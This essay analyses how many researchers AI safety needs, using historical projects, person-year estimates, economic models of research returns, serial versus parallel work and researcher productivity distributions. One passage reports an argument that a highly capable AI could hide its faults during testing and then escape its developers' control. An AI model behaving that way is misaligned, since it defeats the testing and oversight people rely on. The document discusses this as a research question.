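Most entries in the researcher column are in the low thousands, which seems to support McAleese, but all the entries between 2,000 and 3,000 come from the chatbot. The column's only total from an official record is NASA's, which is over 13,000 excluding contractors.

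### Missing failures

The past projects used in these estimates nearly all succeeded. Suppose that 20 projects each have 3,000 researchers and only five reach their goal. A forecaster working from a list of famous successes would see only those five and could conclude that 3,000 people are enough, even though only one in four projects of that size succeeded. To find out whether a few thousand people are enough, the forecaster would also need to count the failed projects of that size.

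Such failures are easy to find. Scientists have been trying to develop an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, but none has reached the public. ITER itself is a poor example of success, since it is years behind schedule and has yet to run. Physicists have worked on fusion since the 1950s without building a power station.

The listed projects also had a head start. When President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing, NASA's leaders already judged it technologically achievable, according to American Spacecraft. The genome project's scientists already knew how to read DNA but had to do it faster and more cheaply. The vaccine took less than a year partly because earlier researchers had spent decades learning how to deliver genetic instructions into cells, and the count of 2,000 includes none of them. Newton's count of one is also misleading because he relied on Kepler's laws of planetary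 motion and the observations behind them.

AI safety researchers still disagree about whether present methods would work on much more capable systems. If the methods are basically sound, the remaining work resembles the engineering projects in the table. Otherwise, it is more like the decades of research that came before those projects, and nobody kept a list of the people who did that research.

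### A poorly matched class: climate jobs

Another reader of McAleese's post compared the field with work on climate change to show how small it was. The reader cited an official estimate of 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in the United Kingdom in 2023, and 16.2 million jobs in renewable energy worldwide. These are about 630 and 14,700 times McAleese's total of 1,100.

A third reader objected that green jobs are not research jobs. The objection is correct and matters a good deal here, because people who install solar panels or insulate houses apply solutions that researchers have already found, and their number depends on how many roofs and houses there are. A fairer comparison would set AI safety researchers against climate scientists and the engineers who develop new energy technology. Installers have no AI equivalent yet, though people might one day do similar work keeping safety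 systems running at every business that uses AI.

Testing new models matters as well as research, but a comparison can't help a planner if it counts only research jobs on one side and every kind of job on the other.

### Counting total effort

Annual staff numbers also don't show how long a project lasted, and 3,000 people working for 13 years do far more than 3,000 people working for one. The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares total effort in person-years instead. It starts from a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, which runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP to "impossible". P versus NP is an open question in computer science about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

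The essay's author asked AI models to estimate the work behind each label, and got these results:

| Effort | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000 to 30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000 to 6,000 | 55 years so far |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600 to 27,000 | 25 years so far |

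The author then looked at how far the older fields had come when they had received as much work as AI safety has now. At 3,600 person-years, in about 1870, steam engineers had safety valves and most of the relevant physics but still had most of the detailed work to do. At 27,000, close to 1900, they had almost finished. Rocketry reached the same totals in 1945 and 1954, when the best rockets flew about 200 miles and most informed people thought a Moon landing was decades away. The author thinks AI safety is further along than rocketry was but less far along than steam safety was, so he or she expects it to take more work than the steam engine but less than Apollo. The author guesses that AI safety is 10 to 20% done.

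The essay's middle estimate is that AI safety work so far has taken 10,000 person-years. If that is 10 to 20% of the total, another 40,000 to 90,000 remain, which would take 4,000 to 9,000 people ten years. The full range over the same ten years is from about 1,400 people, if the work so far is 3,600 person-years and 20% of the total, to about 24,000, if it is 27,000 person-years and 10%. All these headcounts assume that the rest of the work goes at the same rate per person as the work so far.

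Like McAleese's list, these inputs came from chatbots, whose estimates can be unreliable. When asked for the total effort on AI safety, one model gave a range of 5,300 to 8,700 and another gave 12,000 to 26,000. The gap came mainly from how far each model scaled up McAleese's counts to allow for people he had missed, and the author found no clear reason for the difference. The inputs also mix research with routine labour. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years spent on steam safety, or about two-thirds.

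P versus NP shows why it is hard to convert a problem's difficulty into a number of staff. The author guesses that solving it might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, about as much as steam safety, though Olah's scale ranks it as harder than Apollo. It is hard because it needs ideas that few people are qualified to look for, so a government could not solve it by hiring 100,000 mathematicians. The author doubts that alignment is like this, because most safety work consists of adding one precaution after another, but does not rule it out.

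### When a project gets only one attempt

Engineers on the successful projects could also learn from their mistakes. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay that responds to the same scale, points out that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and that the first steam-powered vehicle followed only in 1769. Its inventor, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, had not thought to include brakes, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Later engineers could add them. NASA also had time to redesign the Apollo spacecraft after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The essay argues that developers might have no chance to correct an oversight like Cugnot's in an AI system much more intelligent than they are, because it could hide its faults during testing and then escape their control.

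If this is right, the size of a past project is a poor guide even when the amount of work is similar, because part of that work was trying things and seeing them fail. One commenter replied that AI development is more gradual than the essay suggests, because developers train and study many weaker systems before each stronger one. Safety researchers can then make mistakes on the weaker systems and correct them. How much they learn from this depends on whether the stronger systems behave similarly, which adding a few thousand researchers would not change.

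### Undershooting and overshooting

A reader who replied to McAleese accepted that a few thousand people might be enough, but thought having too few would be much worse than having too many. The reader was talking about how fast the field should grow as well as how much, and added that it could already be using its resources much faster.

The argument is strong if having too few researchers could lead to a catastrophe while having too many only wastes money. Suppose a funder must choose between employing 3,000 and 10,000 researchers for ten years, at $200,000 each per year. The extra 7,000 researchers cost $14 billion. If there is a 10% chance that the problem needs more than 3,000 researchers but no more than 10,000, hiring them is worthwhile as long as solving the problem is worth more than $140 billion. Anyone who thinks failure could kill most of humanity will easily accept that it is.

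A programme can also shrink quickly. By 1969, NASA's workforce had fallen by 190,000 from its peak, according to Apollo Explorer. A shortage of experienced researchers discovered a year before the deadline cannot be fixed as quickly.

But the calculation depends on the extra people raising the chance of success. If alignment resembles P versus NP, where progress depends on an idea that few people can pursue, the 10% in the example falls towards zero and the $14 billion buys almost nothing. Adding too many people could even do harm if newcomers took up the time of those most likely to find the idea, or if many of them ended up improving AI capabilities instead.

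The argument also sets no limit on the number of researchers. Going from 10,000 to 400,000 would cost another $780 billion over the ten years. Even if there were only a 1% chance that the problem needs that many, the expense would be justified if success were worth more than $78 trillion. Someone who values human survival above that could use the argument to support an Apollo-sized programme, provided that the extra 390,000 people could do useful work. McAleese's reader made a narrower point about resources the field already has, which is easier to accept. If a funder has idle money and a sound project needs staff, the project can hire now, whether the final requirement is 3,000 people or 30,000.

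## How much each additional researcher adds

The person-year estimates for steam engines and rocketry assume that twice as many people would finish the work in half the time. Economists who study innovation usually assume that extra people help less than that. Their models offer a way to estimate how much faster technical safety research would progress if the number of researchers grew from the 600 in McAleese's count to 1,200 or 6,000.

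### The returns exponent

The simplest model makes the speed of research proportional to headcount raised to a power:

speed = c × L^λ

L is the number of researchers, and c stands for everything else that affects how fast they make discoveries. The returns exponent, λ (lambda), describes how that speed changes with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed by the square root of 2, an increase of about 41%.

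A planner usually chooses a speed first, then works out how many researchers it requires. To go k times as fast, the field must multiply its headcount by k^(1/λ). The table applies this formula to a field of 600.

| λ | Staff to double the speed | Staff for five times the speed | What the next researcher adds, relative to the average one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 (2 times as many) | 3,000 | the same |
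| 0.75 | 1,500 (2.5 times) | 5,100 | three-quarters |
| 0.5 | 2,400 (4 times) | 15,000 | half |
| 0.4 | 3,400 (5.7 times) | 33,500 | two-fifths |

In this model, McAleese's "few thousand" people would also speed up the field by less than their number suggests. Growing from 600 to 3,000 means five times as many people, but the field would be only 3.3 times as fast at λ = 0.75 and 2.2 times as fast at λ = 0.5.

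Duplication is one reason to expect λ below 1. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a factory owner who doubles every input can at least make the same goods twice, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. *AgentRxiv* (2025) reports a small experiment with AI agents in place of people. Three automated laboratories running in parallel wrote 40 papers each, at a total cost of about $280, compared with $92 for one laboratory alone. The three reached performance milestones sooner, but some of their work was redundant, so progress did not triple.

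Researchers also tend to take the most promising projects first. If a funder can pay for 600 people and chooses well, the next 600 will work on ideas that looked worse. Larger teams also need more time to coordinate. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarises Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that communication overhead grows with the square of team size. A team of 10 contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 100 contains 4,950.

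### How past discoveries affect new ones

The economist Charles Jones added a second term in 1995, for the effect of what researchers already know:

speed = c × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of past discoveries. φ (phi) is positive if those discoveries make new ones easier, as a better microscope does for biologists, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries and only hard ones remain. In AI safety, a good tool for reading a model's internal workings might speed up many later projects, which would raise φ. If researchers fix the obvious faults first and the remaining ones are subtle, that lowers φ.

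Returns can diminish because people get in each other's way when many work at the same time (a low λ), or because the work gets harder as it advances, even if only one person is doing it (a low φ). A funder can avoid some of the crowding by hiring more slowly, but no hiring policy changes φ.

### Bloom and colleagues on computer chips

The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They studied industries, products and firms where they could measure both progress and the research effort behind it, and divided progress by effort to get research productivity. For the US economy, they measured effort as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers.

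The paper's clearest case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The doublings continued, but by the end of the period each one took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, reported that chip researchers' productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, which halves it every decade.

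This result does not determine λ. If λ is 1, 18 times as many people did 18 times as much useful research, and each doubling was 18 times as hard. If λ is 0.5, the same people did about 4.2 times as much (the square root of 18), so each doubling was 4.2 times as hard and crowding accounts for the rest. The chip data fit both values equally well, but a safety planner would draw different conclusions from them, because rapidly adding people wastes much of their work only in the second case.

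Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, so each new doubling added vastly more components than the early ones did, yet it took only a modest multiple of the staff. In Jones's formula, with λ set to 1 and A standing for chip density, φ is about 0.8, which means that past discoveries helped chip designers a great deal, but not enough to sustain steady percentage growth without more researchers. Whether ideas are getting harder to find therefore depends partly on whether one expects progress to grow by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year, and nobody has shown which of these suits safety research.

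### Attempts to estimate λ

To separate crowding from rising difficulty, an analyst needs periods when headcount and accumulated knowledge moved differently, and these are rare. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) refitted the model to Bloom and colleagues' data on US productivity from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and research effort had risen together so closely that the 67 years of data carried about as much information as three independent observations. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not rule out zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect. They took this as a sign that the measure of research effort might be poor.

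Erdil and colleagues got a better estimate from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have been improving since 2013. They measured how much less computing the program needed over time to play equally well, and compared this with the number of test games its developers ran. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. In Jones's notation, φ was about 0.5, so earlier improvements made later ones easier. They also cite a meta-analysis of studies across the economy that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort.

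*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, has since drawn on the Stockfish figure for its central exponent of 0.4 for human labour in software research. But Erdil and colleagues measured input as tests completed per day. Computers run these tests, so a project can double them without recruiting programmers. *GATE* relies on the figure only loosely, and its upper value is 1. Its central exponent for money is lower, at 0.14, because it assumes that labour grows proportionally less than spending. At 0.14, doubling the budget would speed up research by 10%.

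*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses λ = 0.75, again for the whole economy. It acknowledges that λ is hard to separate from the rising difficulty of the work. Assuming a lower λ means attributing less of the historical slowdown to rising difficulty. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a φ of about −2.1 if λ is 1, whereas Forethought's paper, with its lower λ, uses −1.4.

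All these models use L^λ, which allows research to reach any speed if enough people join, even at λ = 0.4. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He imagines a robot factory that tries to double its productivity in ten minutes by adding engineers. They would fail however many came, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before starting the next. Trammell argues that the available tools limit how many researchers a project can use at once, and that better tools, such as simulators that allow tests in parallel, raise this ceiling. He is writing about AI systems that do research, whose numbers could grow far faster than a human workforce. He thinks that in the past a lack of researchers has usually limited progress more than the ceiling has. With a few hundred people, the safety field is probably below the ceiling for most kinds of work.

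### Whether compute limits what new staff can do

Researchers who experiment on large AI models need compute. If each researcher must run a fixed number of experiments, a laboratory that doubles its staff without buying more chips gains nothing. The new staff are still useful if better experimental design can substitute for compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers and compute substitute for each other. They used 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages, to measure how far the companies shifted from people towards chips. In their basic model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.6% more compute per employee, which means the two substitute for each other easily.

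Another version of the analysis assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest model, so experiments become more expensive as models grow. The estimate then falls to −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An estimate of zero means extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more of these large experiments.

The data are not good enough to tell which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of R&D compute and final training runs took 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but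 a change in the ratio over the years would. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues report that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Under the standard assumption that each input contributes in proportion to its cost, the exponent on headcount is a third of λ if compute stays fixed. In this middle case, with λ = 0.75, doubling the staff alone would make research 19% faster, and doubling both staff and compute would make it 68% faster.

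Safety teams differ in how much compute they need. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of a shortage of compute, which hiring more people would not have solved. A group that drafts safety standards or works on theory needs very little.

AI agents also make L harder to define, since a laboratory can add research labour by running more copies of a program. Cunningham and colleagues note that if agents can do only some parts of the research, a shortage of people to do the rest may hold up the whole project. Someone who can judge which experiments are worth running might then add more than the formula suggests.

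### What happens in crowded fields

More researchers also write more papers, but their colleagues can read only so many. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They argue that overloaded readers and reviewers rely on famous papers to make sense of new ones, and that when many new ideas arrive together, they compete for attention and none catches on.

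The main measure is whether a paper is disruptive, meaning roughly that later papers cite it without also citing the older work it built on.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share that are disruptive | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000.

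Larger fields still produce more disruptive papers in total. The shares in the table imply 490 a year in a field with 1,000 papers and 13,000 in one with 100,000, so 100 times as many papers yield 27 times as many disruptive ones. For the most disruptive 5%, the number rises from 88 to 600, or about 7 times as many. These increases correspond to exponents of 0.71 and 0.42, which are in the same range as the values of λ that economists use. Chu and Evans do not make this calculation, and it counts papers rather than researchers.

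Citations measure progress only indirectly, and large fields also tend to be old, so they may have settled on good ideas for good reasons. Chu and Evans found an effect of field size even after allowing for time, but they do not claim to have ruled out every other cause.

With 1,282 papers at ten conferences in 2025, AI safety would count as a small field. But those conferences accepted about 20,000 papers in total, and the same people review and read many of them, so safety papers may already be as crowded as papers in a much larger field.

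### The case for logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. He started by assuming we don't know how hard a problem is. If it might take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 person-years, it seems reasonable to give each doubling of effort in that range the same chance of being the one that solves it. The expected benefit then rises with the logarithm of the total effort so far. He extended this to fields made up of many different problems, arguing that researchers first solve those that take the least work and that each doubling of resources solves about as many as the last.

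The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed the same law in 1978, after observing that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while scientific resources grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has followed much the same pattern.

The law is encouraging for a small field because the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the number already spent. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a middle estimate of 10,000 person-years of safety work so far. If the total required is equally likely to fall in any of the ten or so doublings between there and 10 million, the next 10,000 person-years would raise the chance of success by about 10 percentage points. The 10 points after that would take another 20,000 person-years, and the last 10 points would take about 5 million. Someone who joins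 now adds ten times as much as someone who joins when the total has reached 100,000.

The argument assumes that people know little about the problem, so it weakens as they learn more. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a back garden, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the last. Testing new AI models may be more like this, since twice as many models need roughly twice as many tests. A Global Priorities Project version of Cotton-Barratt's argument considers a problem with a large, predictable part as well as an unknown one. If the predictable part takes 1,000 units of work, the first few hundred cannot solve the problem, however lucky the researchers are. Some problems may also have no solution, in which case work on them has no value.

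Forethought's paper also tries replacing L^λ with a logarithm, so that the speed of research, and not just its accumulated benefit, rises with the logarithm of headcount. Taken literally, this is much more pessimistic, because a field of 600 people would have to grow to 600 × 600, or 360,000, to double its speed. But counting teams of ten instead of individuals lowers the answer to 36,000 people, which suggests that the formula is better for showing a general pattern than for setting a target.

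### Work that cannot be divided

Additional researchers speed up only the work that can be done in parallel. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this in *A note about differential technological development* with a hypothetical in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four 25-year lines of thought, in which each step depends on the one before. Four people could pursue these at the same time, but adding more people would not finish them in less than 25 years.

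When the serial work has to come before or after the rest, the total time is

T = s + P ÷ L

where s is the number of years that extra people cannot shorten and P is the number of person-years they can share out. Computer scientists know the same idea as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run on many processors. If s is 10 years and P is 6,000 person-years, 600 people need 20 years. The final column of the table also allows for crowding in the shared part.

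| Researchers | Years needed if shared work divides perfectly (λ = 1) | Years needed at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,200 | 15 | 17.1 |
| 2,400 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 6,000 | 11 | 13.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.1 | 11 |

Ten times as many people save nine years at best, and the next tenfold increase saves less than one.

Soares thinks that describing how present AI systems behave is fairly easy to divide among researchers, since many people can make observations at once. He thinks that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial work, like Einstein's on general relativity. He also suspects that a field sometimes can't move on until a new generation arrives, trained on flawed ideas but young enough to replace them. He used the distinction between serial and parallel work to criticise researchers who advance AI capabilities along with safety. If very capable AI is 26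 years away and the serial work takes 25, bringing AI forward by two years leaves too little time for the serial work, which is fatal however much parallel work those researchers finish.

A commenter objected that all his examples of serial work come from theory, and that engineers divide their work much better, citing technological progress in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, but that the field could use an enormous number of engineers once someone works out how to do it in principle. Other readers thought that rough practical methods might be enough to align AI systems of about human ability, which could then help with the theory. If so, s would be smaller, but nobody in the discussion offered a way to measure s.

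The commenter also pointed out that researchers often can't tell in advance which work is serial. Until they can, a larger field has an advantage that the formula leaves out, because more people looking for the starting point of the next step would find it sooner, even if they could not speed up the step itself.

### Returns in a young field

Most of the evidence for low values of λ comes from mature fields. A young field may have many good ideas that nobody has tried, so newcomers need not duplicate anyone's work. They can also help existing researchers by building shared tools, reviewing papers or specialising in tasks that everyone used to do badly. If these effects are strong enough, λ could be 1 or higher for a while.

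Some publication data suggest that output per researcher rises as a field grows. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) compared the numbers of papers and authors and found exponents of 1.03 in physics, 1.07 in mathematics and 1.01 in economics. An exponent above 1 means that output per person rises as people join. At 1.07, twice as many authors write 2.1 times as many papers, or about 5% more each. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes a study of six research fields in which the exponent varied. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) found that links between co-authors usually grow faster than the number of authors, with exponents mostly between 1.05 and 1.38.

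These figures are weak evidence about progress. A field can publish more papers per person because researchers split their results more finely or add their names to more projects, and co-author links show only that people collaborate. Physics and economics are also older fields than AI safety. Chu and Evans's results show that the number of papers can keep rising while the share that changes a field's direction falls.

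Cotton-Barratt cites more direct evidence from a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with its total number of contributors. In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total. In new fields, it grew with the square root, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. If the square-root pattern applied to AI safety, quadrupling the field would double its number of first-rate researchers, which is better than logarithmic growth but well short of constant returns.

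The counter-argument is still plausible for the parts of AI safety on which *Whose Safety?* found very few papers, such as control and deceptive behaviour, because someone who joins a neglected area is unlikely to repeat a colleague's work. But most newcomers evidently choose the busy topics, perhaps because those have more supervisors and jobs, so the average new researcher may add much less than they could by working on an untried agenda.

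A fivefold speed-up requires 3,000 researchers if returns are constant, or 15,000 if progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Under either assumption, a planner could reasonably support hiring the next few hundred, preferably for work that few people are doing, and then looking at the results.

### Why there is no estimate for safety research

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of λ for AI safety research. Trammell says the limits on working in parallel have "barely been studied" even for AI research in general. Anyone who applies the values of 0.4 and 0.75 to safety is using figures that come from a chess program and from assumptions about whole economies.

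The effect of adding researchers would be unusually hard to estimate for safety. Safety researchers have no agreed measure of how much of their problem they have solved, whereas chip designers can count components and chess programmers can play test games. The headcounts are also rough and cover only a few years, during which the field, its funding and the AI models it studies all grew together. Even with a perfect measure of progress, researchers would face the same difficulty that Erdil and colleagues had with US productivity.

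Trammell suggests an experiment that avoids some of this. Researchers would give the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to AI agent teams of different sizes and compare how far each gets in a fixed time. Because every team starts from the same point, this separates the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the work. In a safety version, the teams might look for faults planted in a model. The result would be a value of λ for AI agents on one task with a clear score, and tasks like that are the safety work most likely to divide well.

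## Whether a few exceptional researchers matter more than numbers

The formulas for research speed use the number of researchers and treat them all as average. If a handful of people do most of the important work, a field of 600 could halve or double in size with little effect on its speed. A planner would then care more about who joins the field than about how many people do.

### How unevenly researchers publish

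In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers that individual chemists and physicists had published and found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors who publish one paper, about 25 publish two, 11 publish three and one publishes ten. Excluding anyone with more than ten papers, such a group has 155 authors and 294 papers. The nine most prolific authors write 67 of the papers, or 23%, and the 100 who publish once write 34%. Later researchers found that the exponent varies between disciplines.

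Distributions of this kind are heavy-tailed, meaning a small share of people produces a large share of the output. Height is not heavy-tailed, since nobody is twice as tall as the average adult.

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for promoting eugenics, looked for the cause. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, reported that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. He suggested that a paper gets finished only if its author clears a series of hurdles. The ecology blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists the eight he named:

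- thinking of a good problem
- being able to work on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- deciding when to stop and write up
- writing adequately
- profiting from criticism
- submitting the paper to a journal
- persisting with the changes the journal asks for

If a person's chances at each of the eight hurdles multiply, small advantages compound quickly. Someone 50% better than average at all eight produces 1.5^8, or about 26 times, the average output, while someone excellent at seven but hopeless at the eighth produces almost nothing. When many independent factors multiply like this, output tends towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve.

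Readers of the blog post pointed out that scientists can share the hurdles. Suppose one researcher is 50% above average at the first four hurdles and 25% below average at the other four, and a colleague has the opposite strengths. Each alone produces 1.6 times the average. If they work together and each handles only their stronger hurdles, the pair produces about 26 times the average, or 13 each. The calculation ignores the time they spend explaining things to each other, but it suggests that some of what looks like individual brilliance could come from a well-matched team.

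### Six people or three hundred

The Pareto distribution is a common model for very unequal quantities such as wealth. The share of people who produce more than some amount x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is greater than 1, the most productive fraction p of the people produce a share of the total equal to

p^(1 − 1/α)

With α = 1.5, the top fraction p of researchers produces a share of the total equal to the cube root of p. The top 1% therefore produce about 21.5% of the total. The top half produce 79.4%, and the bottom half produce the remaining 20.6%. In a field of 600, the top six researchers produce about as much as the bottom 300.

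The result depends heavily on α, and real measures of research output mostly have thinner tails. *How much does performance differ between people?*, by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, reviews the evidence for jobs from mail carrier to company founder. Its main figures for scientists come from a 2016 paper in *Science* by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, who took physics papers published between 1893 and 2010 and selected the 2,887 authors with long, regular careers. The top 1% of these physicists wrote 4.0% of the group's papers and received 7.2% of its citations.

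The table compares these figures with the Pareto example. The shares for the bottom half and the last column are calculated, using log-normal curves for the physicists.

| Distribution of output | Share of the top 1% | Share of the bottom half | Number of people like the bottom half who match six like the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 1% | 50% | 6 |
| Physicists' papers | 4.0% | 28% | 42 |
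| Pareto, α = 3 | 4.6% | 37% | 38 |
| Physicists' citations | 7.2% | 19% | 112 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 29% | 102 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 21.5% | 20.6% | 313 |

Six physicists at the top of the citation ranking have about as many citations as 110 from the bottom half, which is still a large difference but only about a third of the Pareto result. Finding an academic measure with a tail as heavy as the worked example's requires a more selective group. Daniel and Todd report that among scientists with an above-average share of citations to papers in *Nature*, the top 1% held 26% of the citations, which corresponds to an α of about 1.4. They suggest that tails generally get heavier as the group gets more elite, partly because its members have had more time for early success to bring further success.

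Output is much more equal in ordinary jobs. Among applicants for jobs such as cook, Daniel and Todd put the 99th percentile at 1.7 times the median and the best worker in 10,000 at only 2.2 times, so the top 1% can't produce much more than 1.9% of the total. Daniel and Todd report 3.7%, which is about twice that and almost the same as the physicists' 4.0% for papers. They warn that they did not check their spreadsheets thoroughly. With the corrected figure, the gap between science and routine work is wider than their summary suggests.

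### Luck and cumulative advantage

Citations exaggerate differences in ability because they also reflect luck. Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate the two with a simple model:

citations to a paper = Q × p

Q stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and p represents luck, which varies randomly from paper to paper. A scientist's total depends on Q, the number of papers they write and the value of p for each one. The model fits the physicists' records better than one in which all scientists have the same ability.

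Luck accounts for most of the variation between single papers. It largely averages out over a career, and Daniel and Todd read the results as showing that ability (Q) is the main reason career citation totals differ so much. But the 99th percentile for Q is only 2.9 times the median, compared with 7.5 times for career citations. The most cited researchers tend to combine high ability, many papers and good luck.

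Sinatra and colleagues also found that any paper in a scientist's career is equally likely to be the most cited. Scientists often have their biggest success early, but only because they write more papers then. A 2018 study by Liu and colleagues adds that a scientist's best papers tend to come close together, in a hot streak that can start at any point. A funder who drops people because their first few papers made no impression will lose some who would have done important work later.

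Averaging over many papers doesn't remove cumulative advantage, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. A researcher with one well-known paper finds it easier to get grants, good students and a job at a famous laboratory, all of which lead to more papers and more readers. Suppose two researchers have equal ability, but one gets an early job at a laboratory where she writes twice as many papers and each gets 50% more citations. She will have three times as many citations in total as the other researcher. Sinatra's model would attribute the extra citations per paper to her Q, because that advantage lasts throughout her career, and a reader might mistake it for talent.

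Commenters on *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* made the same objection to his hurdles, and noted that the Matthew effect could produce a very similar distribution on its own. The advantage could be large in AI safety. A researcher at a leading AI company can experiment on models that outsiders cannot inspect, and readers pay attention to whatever the company publishes. Moving there may raise a researcher's citations more than any difference in ability would.

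### How far anyone can predict performance

A funder has to choose people before they do the work, and Daniel and Todd stress that people's results can differ greatly even when predictions about them do not. Lottery winnings are very unequal because a few people win jackpots, and nobody can predict who those people will be. The number of tickets a person buys does predict how much they will win, but someone who buys ten tickets has only ten times the expected winnings of someone who buys one.

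The same reasoning applies if performance is intelligence multiplied by luck:

expected performance = measured intelligence × average luck

Measured intelligence follows a bell curve, so predictions based on it do too, however unequal the results are. In Sinatra's data, a funder who knew every physicist's Q, but not how many papers each would write or how lucky they would be, could expect the top 1% by Q to receive only about 3.1% of the citations. The funder could expect six of them to receive as many citations as about 29 physicists from the bottom half by Q, compared with 112 in hindsight.

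Nobody can observe Q directly, so Sinatra and colleagues estimated it from early papers. Their estimates predicted Nobel prizes much better than chance. The number of papers a physicist had written was almost useless as a predictor. But the model's forecasts for individuals were often wrong. After 20 papers, its forecast of a scientist's later h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of the most prolific scientists. The method is also slow. It counts citations ten years after publication, so an estimate based on a scientist's first six years takes 16 years. Most AI safety researchers have been in the field for much less time than that.

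Employers usually rely on tests and interviews, and psychologists disagree about how well these work. One meta-analysis cited by Daniel and Todd found a correlation of 0.65 between general mental ability and job performance. Two earlier analyses of broadly the same data found 0.51 and 0.22. The results differ because the analyses corrected for measurement error and missing applicants in different ways. Conscientiousness has a correlation of about 0.2 with job performance. A correlation of 0.5 means the test accounts for a quarter of the variation in performance.

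The next table shows the share of the truly best 1% of applicants who would get into a training programme that admits its highest scorers, assuming that scores and performance have the usual bell-curve relationship once both are converted to ranks.

| Share of applicants admitted | Correlation 0.22 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 26% | 42% |
| 10% | 24% | 52% | 71% |
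| 30% | 52% | 82% | 94% |

An admission rate of 3% is realistic for the most competitive safety fellowships. A programme that selective would turn away about three-quarters of the best applicants if its admission scores had a correlation of 0.5 with later performance. It would have to admit ten times as many people to include four-fifths of the best. Estimates of such correlations come mainly from ordinary jobs, and nobody seems to have measured one for safety research.

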